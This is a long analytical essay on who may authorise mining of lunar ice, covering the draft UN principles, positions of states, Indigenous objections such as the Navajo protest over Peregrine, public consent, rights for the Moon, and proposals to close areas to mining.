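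In January 2025 the Moon Agreement had 17 parties: Armenia, Australia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Kazakhstan, Kuwait, Lebanon, Mexico, Morocco, the Netherlands, Pakistan, Peru, the Philippines, Türkiye, Uruguay and Venezuela. Saudi Arabia joined in 2012, signed the Artemis Accords in July 2022, gave notice of withdrawal from the Agreement in January 2023 and left a year later. Its government did not publish a reason, but the order of events suggests that it saw the two commitments as hard to combine. Other parties disagree, and at least nine, including Australia, Mexico and the Netherlands, have signed the Accords and stayed in the Agreement. On the "in place" reading they can do both, as long as they still help to build the regime when the time comes.

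### The draft UN principles

Belgium put space resources on the agenda of COPUOS's Legal Subcommittee in 2017, after the American and Luxembourg initiatives. Two years later Belgium and Greece proposed a working group. According to Riordan and colleagues, some delegations objected that the existing law was sufficient and that new talks might hinder innovation. The subcommittee set up the group in 2021. Its mandate, given in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, includes drafting "initial recommended principles" for COPUOS to agree on by consensus. The General Assembly might then adopt them as a resolution.

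In March 2025, Steven Freeland, an Australian law professor who was then vice-chair, circulated a first text, the United Nations' *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025). One part contained ten principles on which delegations seemed broadly to agree, and another contained the clauses they disagreed on.

| Subject | Broad agreement in March 2025 | Disputed in March 2025 |
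|---|---|---|
| Access | All states may carry out resource activities and must preserve free access to all areas | States may set up temporary safety zones around a site |
| Non-appropriation | Resource activities must not amount to national appropriation | Extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation" |
| Benefits | Activities are for the benefit of all humankind, and science has priority | States may later develop rules for sharing benefits, or share part of what they extract |
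| Environment and future generations | States preserve the environment for future generations, avoid harmful contamination and restore sites as far as practicable | States avoid depleting the resources of an area and protect places of special significance |
| Before mining starts | A company needs authorisation from its own state, which must consult if another state asks | States give prior notice and consult those likely to suffer interference, and may later develop international licensing |

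Neither part would make a mine depend on another state's agreement. The ice company would need its own government's permission, as it does now. Any government could ask for consultations if it had reason to expect harmful interference with activities in space. The licensing state would have to consult in good faith, but could then go ahead even if the other government still objected.

Even the right to consultation is narrow, because it concerns interference with activities. A government that worried about the ice running out, but had no activity there that the robots could disturb, might not qualify. The due-regard clause suits its case better, because it requires states to consider the interests of countries that cannot yet mine but "may wish to do so in the future". The country in the earlier example that started its space programme in year 20 is one of these. The licensing state would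 have to consider that country's interests, but would decide how much weight to give them.

The clause on future generations has a similar limit. Restoring a mined site "to the greatest extent practicable" could mean smoothing the crater floor and removing the machines, but no operator could put the ice back. Only the disputed clause against depletion covers that loss.

Several disputed clauses come almost unchanged from the Moon Agreement, including those on equitable sharing, rational management of resources, and preserves agreed "in consultation with the competent bodies of the United Nations". In the 2025 text, these are subjects that states might take up in a later revision. The parties to the Moon Agreement promised in 1979 to build a regime, but the 2025 text only gives states the option to discuss one.

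### From the first draft to the consolidated text

Delegations went through the March text in Vienna in May 2025. The Open Lunar Foundation, a non-profit observer at COPUOS, reported in *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (2025) that there was wide support in principle for protecting the environment and future generations, but deep differences over benefit-sharing and licensing models.

*Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, 2025), the July version, shows the results. Freeland prepared it with Ayman Mahmoud Mohamed Ahmed of Egypt after they had become chair and vice-chair. They put square brackets around wording on which delegations had not agreed. The preamble now included both "shall" and "should" as options. Some delegations wanted a sentence stating that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations. The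 heading that had given priority to scientific research gained "freedom" and "involvement" as alternatives, though astronomers would benefit much more from priority than from involvement.

Individual states also submitted whole passages, which Freeland and Ahmed printed without naming the proposers. One would have states share technology with developing countries and explore ways to share the benefits of mining under UN auspices. Another would have them consider a special international body to ensure compliance with the law. A third rewrote the whole document as a voluntary framework that gives investors predictability, and mentioned the Artemis Accords favourably. Its description of the working group's mandate repeated the official sentence on future rules almost word for word but left out the final reference to benefit-sharing.

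One short proposed addition to the preamble could matter more than any of these. It would have states take into account that space resources "are an integral part of outer space". Article II forbids the appropriation of outer space, so if the ice is legally part of outer space, a miner's title to it becomes much harder to defend, regardless of the rest of the principles.

The chair and vice-chair issued further versions in October and December 2025. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025), a comment from an observer organisation that favours space settlement, quotes the October wording on extraction. The statement that extraction is not inherently appropriation was still in brackets, among the clauses on which there was no common understanding.

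At the Legal Subcommittee's session in April 2026, the group went through the preamble, definitions and principles in order, as Freeland reported to the plenary (United Nations, *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, automatic transcript). The group asked the chair and vice-chair for an updated text within a week and a consolidated version, translated into all the UN's official languages, by early September. It also planned up to six meetings between sessions, starting on 24 September.

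The consolidated draft came out alongside that meeting. In *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, Ünüvar (2026) explains that Freeland had selected, combined or removed the alternatives in the earlier versions. Ünüvar, a law lecturer at Exeter who advises another observer organisation, reads the draft as a guide to "the formulations around which agreement is emerging". Some of the disputed clauses from 2025 may therefore have changed or disappeared. States can still reopen any of these clauses, and the principles remain non-binding.

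The group hopes to reach consensus by the next session of the Legal Subcommittee, in April 2027. Under its work plan, it must finish the principles that year and send them to the full committee, which must also adopt a final report. If a few clauses are still in dispute by then, the group can drop them, soften them or ask for more time.

### How states line up

The study by Riordan and colleagues is the fullest comparison of positions. They collected the papers that governments and observer organisations sent to the working group in 2022 and 2023, along with the group's reports and recordings. They coded the papers for recurring themes and sorted the themes into four scenarios for the future of space that another team published in 2023. In a "space cartel", large companies with government backing take resources on a first-come basis. In an "Earth-centric gold rush", the same companies are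 in charge, but their role is justified by the relief they bring to the Earth's environment. In "open space", many public and private bodies coordinate through markets and local rules. In "Earth-space sustainability", fair distribution and environmental protection come first.

Researchers found that most non-Western governments wanted safeguards against a first-come, first-served rule. China, Russia and Belarus warned of a cartel. China asked for firm government supervision of private companies. Russia went furthest and wanted resources to keep their international status even after extraction, so a company that mined ice would not fully own the water it produced. Western governments preferred a decentralised arrangement. Luxembourg and the Netherlands promoted the Building Blocks, a set of model provisions that an expert group in The Hague adopted in 2019. Some proposals included a voluntary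 international fund for sharing benefits. Environmental protection played a minor part, and no government or observer asked for a freeze on mining.

Governments disagree, but they do not divide neatly into two blocs. Belgium, which the study places mostly with the West, criticised rules made by one state or a select group of states and warned that they could deepen inequality. Two of the three governments most worried about first-come rules are building a lunar station of their own and could be among the first to arrive. The study's results are preliminary, and the papers all predate the first draft, so they show opening positions rather than what governments would accept now. The Space Review describes a middle group, led by Australia, that favours a new agreement with specific permissions and prohibitions that would support private activity while protecting open access.

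Later debates were similar. At the full committee's 2025 session, some states called national mining laws incompatible with Article II and others defended them, according to the National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025). The United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 64th session* records that Mexico welcomed the first draft and insisted on shared benefit and non-appropriation.

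Few of the governments whose consent this view requires have put their views in writing. UNOOSA lists 18 that sent in ideas for the first draft, out of more than a hundred members of the committee. Mexico is the only one from Latin America, and none is from Africa. Writing such a paper takes lawyers and time, and a small ministry may judge that it has better uses for both. But when a text passes because most members raised no objection, that is weak evidence that they all agreed to it.

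In 2026 the members could not agree on whether to keep the term "developing countries". The Secure World Foundation reports that in February, at the committee's Scientific and Technical Subcommittee, the United States rejected the term in favour of "countries in special situations". At the full committee's session later in the year, delegations tried several substitutes, but China and others wanted to keep explicit references to developing countries, and none of the substitutes won consensus.

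The difference in wording could affect which countries benefit. In UN usage, "countries in special situations" normally means the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria belong to none of these groups, so a benefit clause with the American wording might not cover them. A clause based on capacity, like the one on states that cannot yet mine, would avoid this problem. It would also exclude China, which counts itself as a developing country but can already land on the Moon.

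### The comparison with colonial acquisition

Critics from the Global South, the mostly poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, often say that permissive readings of the treaty repeat the way European powers acquired colonies. The legal scholar Antony Anghie showed in *Imperialism, Sovereignty and the Making of International Law* (2005) how much of international law grew out of those acquisitions. European jurists held that only "civilised" states could make the rules, and the rules then favoured those states.

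The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 is the usual example. Fourteen governments agreed that a power claiming a new stretch of African coast should notify the others and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights. They also promised to look after the inhabitants' welfare. No African ruler took part. Critics see a similar pattern in lunar mining, where a group of capable states settles the procedure among themselves, asks its members to give notice, and promises benefits to everyone else.

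A closer parallel is the US Guano Islands Act of 1856. It allowed a US citizen who found guano, then a valuable fertiliser, on an unclaimed and unoccupied island to take possession of the island and mine it with government protection. The United States could abandon the island once the guano was gone. In 1857 an American claimed Navassa, an island near Haiti. Haiti protested that the island was Haitian, but the United States rejected the protest and has kept Navassa ever since. The United States had used its own law to open the island to mining over the objection of a weaker state.

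Defenders of national licensing reply that nobody lives on the Moon, so mining there drives no one from their land and forces no one to work. They add that Congress claimed no territory in 2015, whereas the Guano Islands Act allowed a form of possession. Both points are correct, and they rule out a comparison with the worst of what colonial powers did. But neither resolves the complaint that the states with the means to take something also decide whether taking it is allowed, or the worry about latecomers. Countries that were colonies when others industrialised have had less money for rockets, and a first-come rule adds to that disadvantage.

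The choices of the countries it is meant to represent are a bigger problem for the argument. Nigeria, Rwanda, Angola and Senegal have signed the Artemis Accords, and the United Arab Emirates has its own mining law. Some of these governments may think they will do better by joining a mission than by voting in Vienna. Critics can answer that a country may accept the terms on offer without having chosen them, but they would have to show this for each country.

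### What consensus costs

The main objection to deciding together is practical. COPUOS works by consensus, so any member can block a text. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of 104 members independently has a 99 per cent chance of accepting a given draft. The chance that all accept is 0.99^104, or about 35 per cent. If each has a 95 per cent chance, it falls to about half of one per cent. The true odds are better because governments do not decide independently. They bargain, follow allies and dislike being the only one to object. The calculation still shows why negotiators remove contested clauses until the text contains little that a member might reject.

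The committee's record supports both sides. It has not produced a treaty since the Moon Agreement, and after about sixty years of discussion its Legal Subcommittee has still not agreed on where outer space begins. But every member accepted its voluntary 2019 guidelines on the long-term sustainability of space, which took a working group most of a decade. The Open Lunar Foundation's *Inside COPUOS* points to these guidelines and describes the committee as a central means of interpreting the treaty and putting it into effect.

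If states vote instead of seeking consensus, those whose activities the rules cover may not accept the result. In 1982, after COPUOS had failed to agree on rules for satellite television broadcasts across borders, the General Assembly adopted a set of principles by 107 votes to 13. The opponents included the United States and other Western states that were likely to do the broadcasting, and they never regarded the principles as binding. A majority of the Assembly could also adopt principles on lunar mining, and the states that license mining could ignore them.

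Satellite orbits are a more hopeful precedent. In the 1970s, developing countries complained that the first users would fill the best positions in the geostationary orbit. In 1988 the members of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and communications, adopted a plan that reserved at least one position, with frequencies, for every member state. States that already had satellites accepted the plan partly because any country can jam a signal, so they needed everyone's cooperation. Riordan and colleagues mention the regulation of radio frequencies as a possible source of ideas for the Moon. But a company mining a lunar crater with robots would need much less cooperation from absent countries.

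The effect of a veto also depends on what happens when talks fail. Under a rule that nobody may mine without a common regime, one government could stop all mining by refusing to agree to the regime. Opponents of the Moon Agreement fear this, but no such rule binds the main space powers today. If the talks on the principles collapse in 2027, the states with mining laws can go on licensing, and China and Russia can go on planning their station. A government that objects to the mining therefore gains nothing by blocking the principles, and one that is content with national licences loses little if they fail.

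## The view that peoples and publics must have a say, not only states

Even if every government in COPUOS approved the ice mine, many people who care about the Moon would have had no part in the decision. A government speaks abroad for everyone in its territory, including peoples whose view of the Moon it does not share, and hardly any voters choose a government for its lunar policy. Supporters of this view conclude that a government cannot consent on behalf of everyone it represents.

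Indigenous peoples claim a say in space mining as political communities that existed before the states around them and have their own relationship with the sky. The general public claims one because the use of space is the province of all mankind, and mankind consists of people rather than states. These claims can conflict, since most people might welcome a mine that a small Indigenous nation regards as desecration.

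### The Navajo Nation and the Peregrine lander

The Diné, or Navajo, of the American Southwest regard the Moon as a deity and avoid the remains of the dead. In January 1998 NASA launched Lunar Prospector, an orbiter that later found signs of polar ice, carrying an ounce of the planetary scientist Eugene Shoemaker's ashes. Albert Hale, then president of the Navajo Nation, said that people might study the Moon and walk on it, but that leaving human remains there was sacrilege. Barentine's *‘Unacceptable to our people’* quotes NASA's director of public affairs, who replied that if the agency ever discussed "doing something like this again" it would consult Native Americans. NASA crashed the spacecraft near the lunar south pole in July 1999, as planned.

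The next dispute involved Peregrine, a private lander built by the American company Astrobotic, which sold NASA space on it for five payloads. Other customers included Celestis and Elysium Space, which send cremated remains into space for paying families. Celestis alone had the remains of 66 people on board. On 21 December 2023 the Navajo Nation's president, Buu Nygren, wrote to NASA and the Department of Transportation, asking them to postpone the launch, due on 8 January, and to consult the Nation immediately (Navajo Nation, *Navajo President Buu Nygren asks NASA to delay January moon launch*, 2023). He later added that the Nation did not oppose science or space exploration (Navajo Nation, *Statement on human remains to be sent to moon*). The Nation's Washington director, Justin Ahasteen, said it claimed no sovereignty over the Moon.

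Nygren relied on the 1998 promise, a 2000 executive order on consulting tribes, a 2021 presidential memorandum that reinforced it, and a 2021 agreement between federal agencies on sacred sites. These gave him less legal support than he suggested. The agencies had stated that their agreement was voluntary and unenforceable. Michael Listner, who writes on space law, points out in The Space Review's *The intersection of cultural beliefs and mythos with non-governmental space activities* that the passage on "celestial bodies" in the federal guide Nygren quoted refers to places on Earth with a view of them. Listner also could not find NASA's 1998 letter of apology. The promise, as Barentine quotes it, covered only what NASA itself might do.

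SpacePolicyOnline's *Biden Administration to Consult with Navajo About Human Remains on the Moon* describes the responses to the Navajo Nation's objection to sending human remains to the Moon. In 2024, the manager of NASA's lander programme said that the agency had no framework for telling companies what they could fly. The Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses launches, said that the law limited it to safety and national security. Astrobotic replied that the remains would stay inside the lander, and its chief executive regretted that the objection had come so late, since the company had announced the mission by 2015. Charles Chafer, the head of Celestis, said that nobody owned the Moon, that there was no "religious test" for space activities, and that no mission would win approval if every religion's beliefs counted. Officials met the Nation's leaders on 5 January, and the rocket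 took off three days later.

No agency was responsible for weighing the objection. NASA's lack of power was partly a choice, though, because its lunar contracts can include conditions that protect things people care deeply about. In 2020, Congress told NASA to write protections for the Apollo landing sites into those contracts.

Peregrine began leaking fuel within hours of launch, never reached the Moon, and re-entered the atmosphere over the South Pacific on 18 January. In February, NASA's administrator met Nygren and the speaker of the Navajo Nation Council. According to the Navajo Nation's *Navajo President Buu Nygren, Navajo Council Speaker Crystalyne Curley urge protection*, NASA was willing to review its policies but would make no firm commitment before a legal review. That June, a NASA official asked an audience at the National Congress of American Indians how to go into space responsibly,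 but the office that sent the official has since closed. Barentine wrote in 2025 that American law still did not restrict launching human remains to the Moon or require consultation first. The certificate that the Department of Commerce proposed in 2026 would not fill this gap, because cultural harm is not a ground for refusing it.

The dispute could recur. Astrobotic announced in 2026 that it had won NASA contracts for two more Peregrine landers, and Celestis is still selling memorial flights.

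### Other peoples' accounts of the sky

The Navajo objection concerned human remains, and Nygren did not ask NASA to prevent mining. Other peoples describe relationships with the sky that large-scale extraction might harm more directly.

Bawaka is a homeland of the Yolŋu people on the coast of northern Australia. Yolŋu elders and university researchers publish together as Bawaka Country, a name that credits the land as an author. In a 2020 article in *Political Geography*, they wrote about Guwak, a songspiral (a cycle of ceremonial song) that guides the dead to the River of Stars, the Milky Way. They regard the sky as part of Country, the living land to which people belong, and see plans to colonise space as a threat to the bond between the living and their ancestors there. Mary-Jane Rubenstein, a philosopher of religion, reports in Discover's *Astronomers Warn How We Could Explore Other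 Planets Without Exploiting Them* that Bawaka's people have raised the same concern about large satellite networks.

Inuit elders also say that their ancestors live on celestial bodies, according to Rubenstein. In 1987 the folklorist M. Jane Young published an Inuit response to the Apollo landings. The speaker said that Inuit shamans had been visiting the Moon for years, and that what mattered was how visitors treated the relatives who lived there. The speaker thus accepted travel to the Moon but set terms for behaviour there. This position does not easily fit a law concerned only with whether someone owns the Moon.

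A Mi'kmaq contributor to Contrario ICL's *Celestial bodies as human burial sites?* (2024) wrote that the Moon is also sacred to the Mi'kmaq of eastern Canada, but declined to speak about the harm that Peregrine did to the Navajo. Under any system of consent, then, a company could not treat the agreement of one Indigenous people as the agreement of all.

### Free, prior and informed consent

The legal standard these peoples most often invoke comes from the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007 by 144 votes to 4. Under Article 19, states must consult Indigenous peoples in good faith, through the peoples' own institutions, to obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. Article 32 applies the same standard to projects on Indigenous lands, particularly mining.

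"Free" means that nobody has pressured or bribed the people who decide. "Prior" means that officials ask before they authorise the project, early enough for a refusal to make a difference. "Informed" means that the people know the project's size, duration and likely effects. Consent is collective, so a people can give it through its council even if some members disagree. The meeting on 5 January 2024 came too late to meet the second condition, because the rocket was three days from launch. Chafer argued that the Navajo could have used the public comment period, but then they would have had to find out about the plan themselves, whereas the Declaration makes the state responsible for approaching them.

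Lawyers disagree about whether a refusal must stop a project. The phrase "in order to obtain" describes the purpose of consulting and does not guarantee the outcome. Article 10 more firmly rules out relocating a people without its consent. In 2007 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that Suriname needed the consent of the Saramaka people for large projects with a major impact on their territory. The United States voted against the Declaration, and when it endorsed the text in 2010, it said it understood the standard to require meaningful consultation but not necessarily agreement.

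Ahasteen, in his contribution to *Resource extraction in outer space*, argues that the standard should apply to policy on exploiting space and calls states and Indigenous peoples co-stewards of it. Article 32 gives him little support, because it covers a people's own lands or territories and the Navajo do not claim the Moon as theirs. Article 19 suits his case better, because a mining licence is an administrative measure that could affect a people's religious life without touching its land. However, the Declaration is not binding, and no court has read it this way. In Canada, where the constitution protects treaty rights, *Indigenous rights, peoples, and space exploration* (2021) asked the national space agency whether treaties between First Nations and the Crown extend to the skies and outer space. If they do, some peoples would have a claim that courts could enforce.

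Barentine goes further than Ahasteen and holds that anything short of free, prior and informed consent contradicts the phrase "province of all mankind". The phrase is weak support for this claim because it leaves open who decides.

### Asking billions of people

In *How would lunar mining affect the cultural significance of the Moon?*, the space archaeologist Alice Gorman (2015) asked how anyone could obtain free, prior and informed consent for an entire celestial body whose "local" community is everyone on Earth, then about seven billion people. She mentioned COPUOS, the UN's cultural agency UNESCO and its expert advisers on monuments as obvious channels, but governments or specialists run all three. Companies might prefer to do their own consultation, as mining firms do when they seek what the industry calls a social licence to operate, but then the companies would choose whom to ask.

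The public as a whole cannot consent the way a patient consents to surgery, because nobody can collect eight billion signatures and a single refusal would block any project that needed all of them. A public can still decide collectively, through a vote or a representative body. In 2021, organisers of a global assembly on climate change tried one method, choosing about a hundred members by lottery.

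An assembly chosen by lottery would represent the public reasonably well but would usually include no one from a small people. There are roughly 400,000 Diné, so only about one in twenty assemblies of 1,000 people drawn at random from the whole world would include even one. Peoples with a distinct claim would need seats of their own. Haramia's *Why We Need Space Ethicists* proposes a similar division for space in general, with planetary institutions for planetary questions and a strong local voice on cultural heritage and colonial power.

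*Is mining in space socially acceptable?* (Tomaswick, 2022) describes a study in which Matthew Hornsey and colleagues asked almost 5,000 people in 27 mostly rich countries about mining in four places. Respondents generally disliked the idea of mining Antarctica or the ocean floor but liked the idea of mining the Moon and especially asteroids. Income and country made little difference. In a second study of about 600 Americans, political views did not clearly predict support, but people who cared more about environmental sustainability were less favourable to lunar mining. Few respondents had probably thought much about the subject before, and people who like the general idea may feel differently about a particular mine. Still, the results suggest that the public may not side with those who want to keep the Moon undisturbed.

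People who follow space closely are more divided. *Examining the meaning of sustainability on the Moon* (Janssen, Law and colleagues, 2026) analysed 277 complete responses from academics, industry professionals, space agency staff and interested members of the public on what sustainability should mean there. Industry respondents tended to stress cost and operations, such as reusable equipment and the use of local resources, while academics more often stressed environmental effects. Respondents supported general definitions more than those taken from NASA's Artemis programme. In *Will future missions to the Moon be sustainable?* (2026), Janssen, the lead researcher, reported that roughly one respondent in five opposed large-scale human activity on the Moon altogether.

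That is about 55 people. If the sample were random, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way, but the researchers sought out people with a demonstrated interest in space, so the figure does not estimate opinion in any wider population. They also asked about sustainability, not about who should decide. Three of the researchers have received NASA funding, though this does not obviously favour either side. The survey is good evidence that the people closest to the subject disagree and that their views vary with their jobs, so a licensing office that consulted only industry would get a skewed sample of views.

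### What an attachment entitles people to

Many arguments for a wider say depend on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should have a voice in it. The political scientist Robert Dahl gave it a well-known form in 1970. Evie Kendal, an ethicist who has taught a class on consent to the use of celestial objects, applies similar reasoning to the Moon. *Five ethical questions for how we choose to use the moon* (Kendal, 2019) argues that both the benefits and the harms of using the Moon could reach everyone on Earth.

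In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick gives a counterexample to the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. If four men propose to a woman, her choice may change all their lives, but nobody thinks the four should vote on it. Being affected is not enough, because the suitors would also need a claim that her choice could violate. A state that licenses a mine could make the same argument against people who dislike the mine. But the woman has authority over her own life, whereas Article II of the Outer Space Treaty denies every state an owner's authority over the crater being mined. The example therefore shows that being affected does not always entitle people to a say, but it does not show that the licensing state may decide alone.

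It is also hard to say what counts as being affected. The naked eye can make out features on the Moon down to roughly 110 kilometres across, so nobody on Earth would see a mine in a small polar crater. Most people would be affected only by knowing it was there. People can be wronged by something they never see, as relatives are when someone digs up a grave. But if knowledge and dislike were always enough, a large enough group could claim a say over almost anything its neighbours did.

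If a people's deep cultural attachment counts, it might give them a veto, a right to be consulted, or only a reason that the decision-maker should weigh.

Chafer's objection is strongest against a veto. Communities differ over what honours the Moon, and Shoemaker's widow could not imagine that he had wanted to desecrate it. If each community could forbid whatever it found offensive, together they might ban nearly all activity, even if no single community had asked for that. A veto over one narrow act is easier to defend. Celestis also sends remains into Earth orbit and deep space, so if it had kept them off the Moon, its customers would still have had alternatives and the Diné would have been spared what they see as the defilement of a deity. There are fewer substitutes for mining ice, although a company could avoid particular sites.

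If an attachment is only a reason to be weighed, officials can acknowledge it and proceed anyway. American courts have come close to this position. In *Lyng v. Northwest Indian Cemetery Protective Association* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the Forest Service to build a road through a forest sacred to several tribes in California, even if it would devastate their religious practice. The majority reasoned that government could not operate if it had to satisfy every citizen's religious needs, which is nearly Chafer's argument. It also found no enforceable rights in the American Indian Religious Freedom Act, one of the laws Ahasteen cites. But it stressed that the government was using its own land. The United States does not own the Moon, so that part of the reasoning does not apply there.

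States also protect what they themselves value in space. In Section 9 of the Artemis Accords, signatories commit to preserving outer space heritage. A writer for Völkerrechtsblog objects that they mean landing sites and rovers and leave out what Indigenous peoples value. These governments have accepted that protecting a landing site can limit where a company may work, so they cannot consistently dismiss every other cultural claim as irrelevant to mining.

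A right to be consulted falls between these positions, and it is what the Navajo Nation asked for. Listner warns that it would set a dangerous precedent. In his scenario, an American company applies to harvest ice at the Moon's south pole, China protests that the mission insults its own traditions about the Moon while tribes ask for consultation, and the delay allows a Chinese lander to arrive first. But a rival could gain little by objecting if officials had to finish consulting within the 120 days that the Commerce proposal allows for a decision. A contributor to Aerospace America's *Why indigenous tribes in the U.S. must have a voice* stresses that the American duty to consult tribes comes from a relationship between governments within the country. Honouring that duty would therefore not oblige Washington to treat a foreign embassy in the same way. Listner also thinks China would hesitate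 to use Article IX to object in this way, because doing so would strengthen a duty that also binds China.

A right to be consulted therefore has the best support of the three. It imposes little burden, respects a claim that the licensing state cannot override as an owner could, and leaves other peoples free to disagree. It would need to cover the whole mining plan, including any sites the robots choose later.

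### A guardian for the Moon

Some writers would give the Moon itself a say. In 1972 the American law professor Christopher Stone proposed that courts appoint guardians for natural objects, much as they do for people who cannot manage their own affairs. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and gave it two guardians, one nominated by the Crown and the other by the Māori tribes with interests in the river.

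The Moon Village Association, a non-profit based in Vienna, held a forum on legal personality for the Moon in August 2020. The discussion led five people, including Gorman and the lawyer Michelle Maloney, to write what became the Australian Earth Laws Alliance's *Declaration of the Rights of the Moon* (2021). The declaration describes the Moon, including its ice and the space around it, as "a sovereign natural entity in its own right" and lists rights such as continuing its cycles "unaltered, unharmed and unpolluted by human beings". The Alliance's register shows 385 signatures. The declaration is not legally binding, according to Eco Jurisprudence Monitor, which tracks such initiatives.

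Read literally, a right to remain unaltered would forbid even drilling a core sample for science. A guardian bound by it could never agree to a mine, so the declaration would ban mining rather than make it subject to consent. The drafters also call the Moon an intelligent ecosystem, a description with no scientific support. A guardian with more discretion would need some idea of what is good for the Moon, which is harder to identify for lifeless rock than for a river full of fish. In practice, the guardian would probably defend human interests, perhaps those of science, religion or future generations.

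The drafters did not say who would appoint this guardian. New Zealand could divide the choice between two parties because the river lies in one country and particular tribes have ancestral ties to it. A single government that appointed a guardian for the Moon would be claiming to speak for a place that Article II forbids it to own. COPUOS decides by consensus, so any state with a mining law could block a strict candidate. The General Assembly could appoint one by majority vote, but national licensing offices would not have to heed the guardian. Campaigners could choose a guardian themselves, but with 385 signatures they would have little authority to speak for mankind.

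A guardian with legal standing to complain but no power to permit mining would raise fewer of these problems. It could demand a company's extraction plans, publish objections and ask for an independent review. Two or three bodies representing different groups could even appoint rival guardians, since no guardian would hold a veto. But a government would first have to write the guardians' right to be heard into its licensing law.

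## The view that some places should be closed to everyone

The Declaration of the Rights of the Moon would forbid mining everywhere, no matter who agreed to it. Other writers would allow mining in general, but they hold that nobody's agreement should open certain places to it or let the total taken pass a certain limit. If they are right, the ice company would have to leave some craters alone even if it had a licence from its own government and the approval of every member of COPUOS.

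Some supporters of closure want to keep places for science, some want to leave resources for later generations, and some think that celestial bodies matter in themselves. The reason for a closure determines whether anyone could ever lift it.

### The one-eighth limit

In *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019), the astrophysicist Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan argue that as long as economic growth stays exponential, humanity should use at most one eighth of the Solar System's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness. These materials include the planets and their atmospheres, moons, rings, asteroids and comets. They exclude the Sun, and would also exclude Jupiter if its gravity made removing material too costly. All generations share the same eighth.

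Their idea of wilderness comes from the US Wilderness Act of 1964, which describes land where people visit but do not remain. Scientists could still work in such a place if their visits were occasional and did little harm, but nobody could use it as a source of materials.

The limit applies to the total, not to each object. Elvis and Milligan would measure use by surface area on planets and large moons, and by mass among the asteroids. Miners who used a fifth of one region would have to offset that by using no more than a twentieth of a comparable one. Regulators could also steer companies away from rare objects, for example by counting each tonne from Ceres, the largest asteroid, as two. Elvis and Milligan doubt that any central authority could govern the whole Solar System, so they expect the parties involved to negotiate these trade-offs.

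They want to set the limit centuries before anyone could reach it. Steady growth would take use from one eighth to everything in three doublings, which they estimate would take about 60 years, and people tend to notice such growth late. Agreeing on a limit is also easier before companies and governments have investments to defend. They rejected a lower limit, such as one sixteenth, because a small error in the estimated growth rate would then greatly change the predicted date of exhaustion. The limit could lapse if growth stopped being exponential, or if people developed a reliable way to stop it in time.

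The proposal leaves a lot of room for mining. One eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is about a million times the Earth's known reserves of iron ore. The limit also does little by itself to protect a lunar crater. Permanently shadowed ground makes up well under one per cent of the Moon's surface, so miners could strip all of it and still be far below one eighth of the Moon by area. Elvis and Milligan say that the eighth is an upper limit, not an entitlement, and that unusual places may need stronger protection.

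McDowell (2026), in *No cities on the Moon*, calculated that the shadowed polar craters may hold roughly a billion tons of water. That would support a million people for no more than about a century, even if they recycled 98 per cent of it, as astronauts do on the International Space Station. If regulators treated polar ice as a category of its own, a one-eighth limit would leave those people enough for less than 13 years at the same rate. Large, permanent settlements would need recycling about ten times better, or about ten times as much water.

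These figures are a good reason to care about later users, but if every generation must leave the ice for the next, no generation can use it. Concern for later people seems to support rationing, slower extraction and better recycling more than closing the deposit. A defender of mining could add that the first miners may leave their successors something more useful than ice, such as the means to fetch water from asteroids.

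Elvis and Milligan can reply that their limit is meant to leave room to slow growth before resources run out, not to hoard them. The reply works, but it makes the wilderness provisional. People with a stable economy could decide to open it, so the closure would leave the decision to them.

### Parks and scientific reserves

Other proposals would protect particular places. In 2004 the scientists Charles Cockell and Gerda Horneck proposed a system of planetary parks on Mars, modelled on national parks. Visitors would leave no waste or spacecraft parts behind, use set routes and landing areas, and sterilise the outside of their suits and vehicles to avoid shedding microbes. No uncrewed spacecraft could land in a park. Elvis and Milligan question this last rule because a crewed landing would probably pollute more than a robotic one. They mention parts of the Olympus Mons volcano and the Valles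 Marineris canyons as places where such rules might apply.

Planetary parks would preserve outstanding landscapes, while astronomers are more concerned with places where they could make observations that are impossible elsewhere. Krolikowski and Elvis (2024), in *Potential And Perils*, call these "sites of extraordinary scientific importance" and say that the Moon has only a handful. Elvis (2022), in *Protecting Sites of Extraordinary Scientific Importance on the Moon*, had made a first inventory, which covers three kinds of astronomy:

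- On the far side, the Moon itself blocks radio noise from the Earth. Radio telescopes there could look for faint signals from the cosmic dark ages, the period before the first stars formed.
- Telescopes for far-infrared light need extreme cold because a warm instrument glows at the wavelengths it is trying to detect. The coldest crater floors would provide that cold naturally.
- Some detectors of gravitational waves, which are tiny distortions of space-time, also need to be very cold and very still. Large shadowed craters could suit them.

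The shadowed craters also hold the ice, so astronomers and the ice company want some of the same ground. Digging there would shake the ground, give off heat and raise dust. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Why scientists are calling for the moon to be better protected*, the political scientist Alanna Krolikowski said that the sites needed protection within "half a decade or so". But the request is modest in area, and in Space4Peace's *Lunar prospectors*, Elvis says that astronomers are not asking anyone to put half the Moon off limits.

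The ice is also scientific evidence. The European Science Foundation's *New ESF Study for ESA Identifies Measures* describes an expert review that the foundation coordinated for the European Space Agency's safety office. The shadowed craters are thought to have trapped water and other easily evaporated substances over billions of years. These deposits may show where the Moon's water came from and preserve chemistry relevant to the origin of life. Spacecraft could contaminate them with engine exhaust and gases released from spacecraft materials. The experts recommended assessing environmental effects, ranking the sites and restricting when missions may enter them. They did not ask for permanent closure, and the foundation presents these precautions as a way to make exploration possible.

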